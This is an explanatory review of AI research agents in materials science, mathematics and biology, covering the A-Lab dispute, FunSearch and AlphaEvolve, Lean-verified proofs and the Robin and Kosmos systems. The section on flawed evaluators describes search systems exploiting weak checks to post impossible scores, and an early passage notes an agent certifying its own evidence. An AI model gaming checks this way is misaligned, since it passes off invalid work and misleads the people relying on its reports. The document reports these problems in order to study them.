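The agent registers each hypothesis with a prediction and a probability that it is true. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is at most 0.2. It shelves hypotheses it can't test further, and can refine or merge hypotheses only after testing them or attaching evidence. It can't delete anything, and each entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so tampering would be visible.

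In one test, an agent had to explain which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favours. It gave one electronic explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered this to 0.14 after seeing the evidence. It then gave a revised version 0.58, but lowered that to 0.18 after checking it against the evidence. A finished paper would probably have left out both failed explanations.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that made and revised plans without the protocol, using three runs of each. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its research steps on tests and, as expected, none on updating stated beliefs, because it had no tool for recording them. The comparison shows that the protocol makes an agent write down its beliefs, but it doesn't show that the agent's conclusions are more accurate.

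The main weakness is that the agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own evidence. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have been right to be confident, or, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, it may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. An independent auditor could use the log to check the evidence.

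Few developers publish records that would allow this. In Ding and colleagues' audit of 24 systems, developers released code much more often than random seeds or execution traces. Two-thirds disclosed how they selected their results. A second rater, who saw only abstracts, agreed with the first on released materials in 90 per cent of cases, but on selection and novelty checks in only 60 per cent. The figures for code and traces are therefore more dependable than the figure for selection. Ding and colleagues didn't check whether the released code still runs.

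### Registering hypotheses in advance

An agent's developers can still leave whole runs out of a log they keep themselves. Preregistration means publicly recording a hypothesis and a plan for testing it before seeing the results. It is mandatory for clinical trials but less common elsewhere, partly because it makes extra work for researchers.

Bisht and colleagues want AI scientists to register every hypothesis in a public repository before starting any simulation or automated experiment. An agent's software could do this automatically. A reader who saw one significant result from 1,000 attempts could then look up the other 999 and correct for them. The repository would also preserve the failures that journals rarely publish. Bisht and colleagues admit that it would be hard to get research groups to agree to the system and comply with it.

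A harder problem is that an agent can run the analysis first and register it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for research that relies on language models. Once a model is available, a researcher can run and revise an analysis repeatedly, so the paper's title suggests registering the analysis for a model that isn't out yet. The same problem arises with public datasets, where an agent could find a pattern in a few minutes and then register it as a prediction. The date on the entry wouldn't show that the analysis came first.

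Preregistration is therefore most convincing when the data don't exist yet or when someone else controls them. A robotic laboratory could be programmed to start an experiment only after the agent has registered its prediction. For existing data, an independent group could release half for exploration and withhold the rest until the agent has committed to a hypothesis and an analysis. Readers would still have to count the registered hypotheses, because if an agent registers enough false ones, some of its predictions will appear to come true by chance.

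## Why were the A-Lab's new materials disputed?

A robotic laboratory can produce new data to test a prediction, but its software still has to identify what the robots have made. This was the main difficulty at the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. In November 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and they called the compounds novel. Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, argued that the data didn't support this. *Nature* published a correction in January 2026.

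### How the A-Lab chose and made its targets

Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) describes the A-Lab as a 600-square-foot room with three robotic arms, eight furnaces and about 200 powdered ingredients, where robots work around the clock. Its target materials came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal structures. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) explains that people set the rules for choosing them. The researchers kept compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or very nearly so, and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known structures. They then removed compounds that would react with air and those whose ingredients were hard to get.

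For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published recipes generated up to five new ones. The first recipe for MgNi(PO₃)₄ used the most common ingredients for magnesium, nickel and phosphorus. The second adapted the recipe for a similar compound by replacing the barium ingredient with a nickel one. Another model set the temperature. The robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays.

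If none of these recipes produced a sample that was more than half target material, a different program planned the next experiments. It used the reactions in the failed attempts as well as the yields, whereas Bayesian optimisation might have used only the yields. It modelled solids as reacting two at a time, recorded what each pair formed, and avoided intermediate products that left little energy to drive the final step.

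This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first recipes formed two phosphates that would release only 8 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom on turning into the target. The program found another route, through an intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom, and the target made up 75 per cent of the resulting sample. In all, the program improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to make.

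### What a diffraction pattern shows

The atoms in a crystal form a repeating arrangement, so a powdered crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles. A diffraction pattern is a graph of scattered intensity against angle. The positions of its peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms are where. A mixture's pattern combines the patterns of all its compounds.

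To identify a sample, chemists often use Rietveld refinement. They propose a structure, or several for a mixture, and calculate the pattern it should produce. Software then adjusts details such as the size of the repeating unit and the proportion of each compound until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining misfit is:

$$R_{wp} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i y_i^2}}$$

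Here $y_i$ is the measured intensity at angle $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the calculated intensity, and $w_i$ gives more weight to more precise measurements. A low value means the proposed structure could explain the pattern, but another structure might explain it equally well.

At the A-Lab, a neural network trained on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements first identified the compounds that were probably in the sample. A second program then did the refinement. According to the supplement by Szymanski and colleagues, it was trained on eight patterns, all from one compound, Li₂MnO₃, and rewarded for lowering the misfit in few steps. Once the software reported that a sample was more than half target, the A-Lab stopped working on that target, so a mistaken identification could also end the search.

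### Ordered and disordered crystals

Sodium chloride (table salt) and potassium chloride have the same crystal structure. If the two form a mixed crystal, sodium and potassium can share the same set of positions at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. The crystal still has a regular framework, and its diffraction pattern looks much like that of either pure salt, with the peaks slightly shifted. In an ordered crystal, each element would have its own positions, which often makes the repeating unit larger and can add peaks to the pattern or change their heights.

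The standard calculations behind the Materials Project can't put three-quarters of a magnesium atom and a quarter of a nickel atom in one position, so the database contains only ordered structures. Even if chemists have already made a disordered compound, the database may list an ordered version of it as theoretical. A search for unknown materials can then select that version, but the laboratory may make the familiar disordered compound instead.

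### The four errors

Palgrave joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to check the results in detail. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products, including two that people had helped to make. They classed 36 of these as claimed full successes and the other seven as partial ones, and counted four kinds of error among the 36:

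| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits very badly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the product is ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

Many compounds had more than one error, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. Because of the third error, two-thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds mistaken for new ones. For example, chemists in the 1980s had described disordered versions of five of the 43 products, all close relatives of the pigment Naples yellow.

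Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, but concluded that it had discovered nothing new, because other researchers had reported all three by the time the *Nature* paper came out. This conclusion is slightly unfair in the case of CaFe₂P₂O₉, which was reported as a natural mineral in 2023, after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted their paper.

The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they offered full alternative fits for only some of the compounds. Their case is strongest where the predicted structure requires a peak that is missing from the measurements.

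### The case of Mg₃NiO₄

Mg₃NiO₄ is one of these cases. The Materials Project predicted an ordered crystal, with magnesium and nickel in separate positions. The A-Lab heated magnesium oxide and nickel oxide to 1,000°C and recorded the attempt as a failure. People then ground up the product and heated it again for four hours, and the team reported making the target in pure form.

The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but Leeman and colleagues could not find it in the measured pattern. They also pointed out that the A-Lab team had used a disordered structure in the fit, although the predicted structure was ordered.

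The size of the repeating unit gave them another clue. It is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide. When the two oxides mix at random, the size should change roughly in proportion to the amount of each. For three parts magnesium to one part nickel, this gives:

$$0.75 \times 4.214 + 0.25 \times 4.172 \approx 4.203$$

The team's own fit also gave 4.203, so the sample was almost certainly a random mixture of the two oxides, which chemists had studied for decades. The corrected supplement lists a 1992 study that covered the same 3:1 ratio.

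X-rays are less decisive for MgTi₂NiO₆ because ordering its magnesium and nickel barely changes the heights of the peaks and adds no new ones. Leeman and colleagues could explain the pattern with a known disordered compound of the same composition and a trace of nickel oxide. The ordered version might still have been present, but the A-Lab team had no evidence for it.

### The reply and the correction

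Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied to Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he accepted a person could do "a higher-quality refinement", but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also provided new evidence that the products contained the right elements. This evidence partly answers doubts about composition, but the right elements can be present without forming the target material, and their presence doesn't show whether a crystal is ordered.

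The *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues followed in January 2026. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. After analysing the patterns again by hand, they upheld 36 of the 40 and found the other four inconclusive, which lowered the success rate from 71 to 63 per cent. These 36 are not the same set as the 36 in the critique. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

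The correction also states that "novel" was intended to mean new to the platform, "not necessarily new to science". The original paper did explain that the targets were new to the recipe software. But its title used the phrase "novel materials", and its summary claimed that the laboratory had "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds". Few readers would have taken "novel" to mean new to the software. The title now refers to "inorganic materials".

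### What remains in dispute

The two groups still disagree about how many targets the A-Lab made: one counts 36 and the other three. Much of this gap comes from how they define success. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the product is an ordered or partially disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues don't, because order can affect a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. For example, Mg₃NiO₄ is a success for the people who reheated it under the broader definition, but a misidentified, well-known material under the narrower one.

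The rest of the disagreement is about evidence. In the hand analysis, the team found that they could fit each of the 36 patterns satisfactorily only by including the target. Leeman and colleagues had found possible matches among known compounds for nearly all the products they examined. They fitted the K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ pattern with a known chromium-free compound plus separate chromium oxide. If this fit is right, the chromium may never have entered the target. Measuring which elements are present in individual grains could help settle such cases.

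The claim that the materials were new to science has little remaining support. The corrected supplement covers 42 targets outside its list of failures: 36 upheld, four inconclusive and two that people made by reheating samples. For 38 of these, it cites earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions. Leeman and colleagues considered the fits for three of the other four too poor to be evidence. The fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, has almost the same diffraction pattern as a known compound without calcium.

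The A-Lab's results are still useful as a test of its recipes. Making a known compound without having seen a recipe for it is an achievement. Published recipes that the software learned from led to 30 of the 36 successes that were upheld. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World that the approach was worthy of a leading journal but that a knowledgeable person still had to determine what the robots had made.

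### Doubts about GNoME

Google DeepMind announced its materials-prediction system, GNoME, at the same time as the A-Lab was announced. GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, and The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading* quotes DeepMind comparing the work to "nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". DeepMind gave the Materials Project 380,000 structures predicted to be stable.

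The A-Lab team chose its targets from the Materials Project and used DeepMind's data as a second check on stability, so the A-Lab's results are only indirect evidence about GNoME. But Leeman and colleagues found similar ordered versions of disordered compounds in the small part of GNoME's output that they examined, and noted that the GNoME paper doesn't mention compositional disorder. They didn't estimate how much of the database this affects. They agreed with DeepMind that it counts in GNoME's favour when other chemists make a compound that GNoME had predicted from older data.

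The problem has since appeared with MatterGen, Microsoft's generative model. Microsoft presented a compound containing tantalum and chromium as a novel material designed by MatterGen. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identified it as a known disordered compound that was already in the model's training data. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) recommends building disorder into prediction models and using AI to decide which candidates need this treatment.

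### Testing the known alternatives

The A-Lab team's main fault was that it tried to confirm each identification without seriously trying to refute it. The lab's neural network could choose among known compounds, but the team then treated a fit to the target as success without showing that known compounds fitted worse. The misfit score couldn't replace that comparison, because a missing small peak barely changes the score even when its absence rules out the predicted structure.

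The A-Lab now uses a program from Ceder's group that makes this comparison. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program searches a tree of combinations of known compounds. It starts with the most prominent compound in the pattern, adds others one at a time, and runs a refinement at each step. It reports every combination that fits well, not only the best. If a predicted structure and a known one fit equally well, it suggests checking the composition with another instrument.

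Fei and colleagues first tested Dara on 20 mixtures of known powders. With eight-minute scans, Dara identified all 20 correctly, while Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18. On 20 products of real reactions in the A-Lab, Dara accounted for every peak in 15 patterns, Jade in 7 and a human expert in 16. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so their close agreement is weaker evidence that Dara is accurate. Accounting for every peak also doesn't prove that the identified compounds are correct.

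These patterns can be ambiguous. For one sample containing lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, Dara found four explanations with misfits between 2.20 and 2.33 per cent, too close together for the lowest to be a reliable guide. All four included the same two main compounds, but the third compound was either silicon dioxide or one of three kinds of cobalt compound.

Dara can also propose chemically unlikely answers, such as metallic sodium in a sample that has been exposed to air. It depends on a catalogue of known structures, so it failed to identify a family of lithium, manganese and titanium oxides that battery researchers have studied extensively but the ICSD does not list. When no combination of catalogued structures fits, the sample may contain a new material or a known one missing from the catalogue, and chemists have to search the literature and make further measurements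 to find out which.

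## What have agents discovered where a computer can check the answer?

AI agents have had their greatest successes in fields where a computer can check the answer. In 2026, these successes included some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a program such as Lean, a widely used proof assistant, can check every step. This can be easier than identifying a powder, for which chemists may need several instruments and a search through catalogues of known structures.

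### A ladder of verifiers

Ding and colleagues arrange the ways of checking a result on a ladder of eight tiers, with formal proof at the top and a language model's opinion at the bottom. The main kinds differ in cost as well as reliability:

| Verifier | Cost of one check | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Computing time, plus the work of writing the proof formally | Almost never accepts an invalid proof, but can't tell whether the theorem is the intended one |
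| Executable test | Usually seconds to hours of computing | Only as good as the test |
| Physical measurement | Hours to months, plus materials and equipment | Noisy, and often open to several interpretations |
| Human judgment | Hours to weeks of an expert's time | Experts overlook errors and disagree |
| Language model's opinion | Often a few pence | May share the blind spots of the model that produced the result |

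A formal proof checker also prevents the false positives that come from repeated attempts. An agent that tests enough false hypotheses will get some past a statistical threshold by chance, but if it submits 1,000 invalid proofs, Lean should reject them all. A valid proof on the next attempt is as good as one on the first, so an agent can be useful even if nearly all its attempts fail.

### Evolving programs

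Evolutionary program search works in a similar way but relies on an executable test. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores each candidate. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs from a stored population.
2. It shows them to a language model, which writes a changed version.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, rejecting it if it crashes or breaks the rules of the problem.
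4. If the new program is good enough, the search adds it to the population.

Older evolutionary methods changed programs at random, which usually broke them. A language model's changes are much more likely to produce another working program. Similarly, small edits to AM's short Lisp programs often produced meaningful mathematics.

If the search kept only the highest scorers, the population would soon consist of variations on one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two remedies. The search can divide the population into "islands" that evolve mostly on their own, or it can keep the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

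The first well-known system of this type was FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024. One of the problems it worked on was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points that contains no line. In eight dimensions, each point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 6,561 points. Three points form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different.

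In two dimensions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form such a set. Adding 02 would complete a line with 00 and 01, and adding 22 would complete one with 00 and 11.

FunSearch used a fixed program that went through the points in order of priority and kept each one unless it completed a line. The language model rewrote only the function that set the priorities, and the evaluator counted the points in the final set. If the program takes the points in numerical order, it keeps exactly those without a 2, because any other point completes a line with two points already kept. Replacing all its 2s with 0s gives one of those points, and replacing them with 1s gives the other. This gives a set of 2⁸, or 256, points.

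The largest set mathematicians had found contained 496 points. One of FunSearch's priority functions produced a set of 512. A computer can check this result almost instantly, because any two points have exactly one third point that completes their line. For each of the 130,816 pairs, it only has to confirm that the third point isn't in the set. The check proves that a set of 512 exists, but doesn't rule out a larger one.

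AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, follows the same cycle but can change a whole program instead of one short function. One of its results was a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) with complex entries using 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 shortcut, applied twice, takes 49.

This small saving grows with the size of the matrix, because a computer can split a large matrix into a 4×4 grid of smaller ones and then split each of those in the same way. Multiplying two 1,024×1,024 matrices takes about 282 million multiplications with Strassen's method and 255 million, or 10 per cent fewer, with AlphaEvolve's.

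Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's method by multiplying out its formulas, but this doesn't show how much better a method could be. The method needs about $N^{2.79}$ multiplications for $N \times N$ matrices, and other methods already had lower exponents in theory. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that OpenAI showed in October 2026 that an exponent of 9/4 is attainable, and proved in November that it can't go any lower. A search for better programs could never have established this limit, because it would have had to rule out every untried method.

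*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

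More recent agents write proofs and also search for better examples. In mid-2025, the main news about AI and mathematics was that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By December 2026, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, as djbinder (2026) notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

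OpenAI made the largest release on 6 October, when it published results on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9 per cent. It listed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Within four days it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 per cent, were counterexamples, which a search can sometimes find without much theory.

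Success rates can also be low on a fixed set of problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 difficult Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 per cent). Because Lean checked the proofs, the failures wasted money but didn't mislead anyone. In a field without reliable checks, it would be hard to tell the few correct answers of an agent that failed this often from its false ones.

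The results can be new without using entirely new ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He still called the solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. The conjecture concerns how much faster a quantum computer can answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of bits than a classical one, with speed measured by how few times the computer has to look at the string.

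The conjecture itself is about polynomials. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example, where each $x$ is a bit:

$$f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$$

The influence of a bit is the change in $f$ when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping $x_4$ always changes $f$ by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping $x_1$ changes $f$ by 0.2, but only when $x_2$ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of $x_2$ is also 0.02, and that of $x_3$ is 0.01. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a polynomial of degree $d$ stays between 0 and 1 and has variance $v$, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of $v/d$, however many bits there are.

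If a quantum computer takes $T$ looks at the string, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the string's bits, of degree at most $2T$. An ordinary computer can estimate this probability by reading the most influential bit, putting its value into the polynomial, and repeating until the remaining polynomial hardly varies. The conjecture guarantees that this works for most strings without exponentially more looks than the quantum computer takes. The result doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers, which relies on a repeating pattern that random strings almost never have.

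David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the effort, and people chose the problem. PSI's system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run. The team then gave it related problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice. Lean accepted the final version.

When Aaronson (2026) wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he did not yet understand the proof himself. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it. Four of those experts, who had proved a special case in August, wrote a guide to the proof. Aaronson also did not know how much PSI's scaffold had contributed compared with the base model.

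### Guided agents and the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture

Carlo Pagano, a number theorist at Concordia University and Google DeepMind, had a larger role in a proof that DeepMind posted in December. The proof settles one case of a conjecture that Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra made in 1984.

In the ordinary integers, 6 factors into primes only as 2 × 3. In the number system that includes $\sqrt{-5}$, it also factors as $(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$. The class group of such a system measures how badly unique factorisation fails there. Its 5-torsion is the set of elements whose fifth power is the identity, and the size of this set is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on). Cohen and Lenstra predicted that the average size over all imaginary quadratic fields, the family that includes this example, is exactly 2. The average would be 2 if, for instance, three-quarters of the fields had one such element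 and a quarter had five.

Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had proved the corresponding result for 3 in 1971, but nobody had shown even that the average for 5 is finite. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how DeepMind's agent system Cogentic did it, using an internal version of Gemini 4. Its coordinator assigns different lines of attack to several agents. Some reviewers then examine each draft separately, while others compare the drafts for shared mistakes. All of them assume each step is wrong and each citation fake until they have good evidence otherwise. Cogentic stores any intermediate result that survives review, even if the rest of the draft fails, and records dead ends. The coordinator isn't allowed to favour any mathematical approach.

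Cogentic first showed that the average grows at most very slowly, and then that it stays below a fixed limit. The team then directed it towards the exact value. A central step was to replace one difficult equation, $5x = 0$, with two simpler ones, $y = 2x$ and $2y = -x$. The second holds because $2y = 4x$, and $4x = -x$ when $5x = 0$. This allowed the agents to adapt geometry that already worked for 3. They then used ergodic theory, which studies the long-run averages of moving systems, to show that the remaining errors cancel.

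Pagano understood the main idea only after the agents had completed the proof, so the proof of the original case was largely their work. He then turned the idea into a general method for any odd prime and gave it to the agents, who used it to find a new proof of the 1971 theorem and to show that the size of the class group is divisible by 3 in a positive proportion of quadratic fields. Cogentic also wrote the main theorems in Lean, and they passed its check.

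### What a correct proof leaves open

Lean can verify a proof of the wrong theorem if the formal statement doesn't match the intended one. For example, someone trying to state that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 might write that infinitely many pairs of different primes satisfy $p - q \le 2$. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 11 is 0, and any pair with the smaller prime first meets the condition. Lean would accept a very short, correct proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't help answer the original question.

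A person therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem. Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of OpenAI's October results came with complete Lean certificates, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For one major result about the Riemann zeta function, the statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition, so there is little room for error. The length of the proof matters much less, because nobody has to read all the code to trust the proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

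Outsiders could not make this comparison for the Cohen-Lenstra proof at first, because DeepMind had not posted the Lean code by 5 December (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*). Sometimes the original problem is also unclear. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, so the mathematician Thomas Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each for his online list (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

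A proof checker also can't show whether a theorem matters. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas. Understanding them may take a while. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years working towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to hard problems. OpenAI's proof came with a Lean certificate, but she found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", as Aaronson (2026) recounts. Other results were useful almost immediately. By the end of October, *Some applications of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis to class groups and small generators* (2026) had used OpenAI's zeta-function theorem to prove new bounds on class groups.

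### When the evaluator is wrong

Program search has a further problem, because a high score may come from a flaw in the evaluator. Suppose the task is to find a function that never falls below zero between 0 and 1 and has the lowest possible average. The right answer is zero everywhere. But if the evaluator checks only 101 evenly spaced points, the following function also passes:

$$f(x) = -\sin^2(100\pi x)$$

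The function is zero at every point the evaluator checks and negative everywhere in between, so its average is −0.5, which should be impossible. A person might never think of this function, but a search that tries thousands of programs and keeps those with the best scores may well find something like it. *AI and Math State of the Art* describes AlphaEvolve as "extremely good at locating exploits" in weak evaluators.

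Checking more points would rule out this function but not one that oscillates faster. A better evaluator would also require a proof that the function can't fall below zero between the points. More searching makes a flawed evaluator more dangerous because the system has more chances to find the flaw, whereas with Lean it only adds chances to find a valid proof.

### Beyond mathematics

Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that checking an answer takes almost no effort in mathematics and program search, while a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. They are still hopeful that agents can learn from such results over days or months. They propose that scientists choose the experiments while the AI system keeps comparing its hypotheses with the accumulating evidence.

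Some of the success in mathematics is likely to carry over to other sciences. Many scientific projects include problems whose answers a computer can check, such as speeding up a simulation without changing its output. Agents can also use quick calculations to discard most of their ideas and test only the rest in the laboratory. A new theorem or a faster algorithm can also help scientists in any field that uses the same mathematics.

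The sceptical argument starts with the number of tests. An evaluator that takes one second can score 86,400 programs a day, whereas the A-Lab attempted 58 targets in 17 days. Faster robots would narrow this gap, but researchers would still have to interpret the measurements, and chemists were still arguing about the A-Lab's X-ray patterns more than two years later. Simulations are quick, but an agent that searches for the best simulated result may exploit an error in the simulation, just as AlphaEvolve exploits errors in evaluators.

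Progress will probably carry over best to problems where a good answer is hard to find but fairly easy to recognise. A laboratory can often measure within days whether a new protein binds to its target. Establishing why a disease develops usually takes many different experiments, and no program can check whether the explanation is complete.

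## What have agents discovered in biology, and who confirmed it?

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean, so someone has to grow cells, make proteins or reanalyse the data to find out whether an agent is right. In the best-known cases so far, the system's own builders or their partners have mostly done this work. "Confirmed" can therefore refer to very different amounts of outside checking, though the builders' involvement doesn't make the results wrong.

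### Robin and macular degeneration

Robin looks for new uses for existing drugs. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues at the research organisation FutureHouse applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries (*Robin*, 2025). Its three agents are Crow, which writes short literature summaries, Falcon, which writes longer reports, and Finch, which analyses experimental data. A separate language model ranks the ideas by comparing them in pairs, much as in Co-Scientist's tournament.

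| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choose the disease | People |
| Review 151 papers, propose ten disease mechanisms with a laboratory test for each, and rank them | Robin |
| Review about 400 papers, propose 30 drug candidates and rank them | Robin |
| Take the top five and test them on cells | People |
| Analyse the measurements | Finch, using prompts that relied heavily on experts |
| Suggest a follow-up experiment and more drugs | Robin |
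| Carry out the follow-up and test ten of the new drugs | People |

In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina swallows and digests worn-out pieces of the light-sensing cells. This process, called phagocytosis, works less well in people with macular degeneration, and Robin proposed finding a drug to strengthen it. In the first round, Y-27632, a compound that blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK), increased phagocytosis. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and Finch found that ABCA1, a gene that helps cells get rid of fats, was about three times as active as in untreated cells. The best drug in the second round was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

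Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a person who analysed the same measurements found a more modest 1.75-fold increase. The result can depend on which signals the analyst counts as coming from single, living cells. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues say there was very little of it, so this probably doesn't explain the difference. Robin can run Finch ten times and combine the answers, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove a mistake that most runs share.

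The experiment also can't show that ripasudil is the stronger of the two ROCK inhibitors, because the team used it at five times the concentration of Y-27632. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer treatment. Robin had proposed feeding the cells pieces of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent *E. coli* particles because these were available. A drug that helps eye cells swallow bacterial particles may not help them swallow pieces of light-sensing cells, which is their normal work.

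According to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. But other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, and had shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in this type of cell. Robin's literature search included a paper reporting this effect in cells from human donors. Robin's contribution was to connect a known effect with a disease in which it might help, and then to try a related drug that doctors already use in the eye. The idea is sensible and may be useful. The team's claim in the abstract to have identified "a novel treatment" goes too far, because they tested the drug only on a laboratory cell line, and did both the experiments and the human analysis themselves.

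Much of the credit for the idea goes to Robin, which proposed both the mechanism and the drug. It had less control over the order of its work, because the team noticed that it almost always called its tools in the same sequence and replaced that part of the agent with a fixed program.

### Kosmos and its shared record

Several of Robin's developers later built Kosmos at the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad research goal, and it analyses the data and reads papers for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*). It doesn't propose drugs for people to test.

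Agents often lose track of what they are doing during long runs. To address this, Kosmos keeps a shared record, which its developers call a world model. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks, adds a summary of each result to the record, and uses the record to choose the next tasks. In an average run, it completes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature searches, running 42,000 lines of code and reading 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or the code behind it.

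To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves. This is a much better check than asking whether a statement sounds plausible. (The counts for each type of statement follow from the published percentages.)

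| Type of statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

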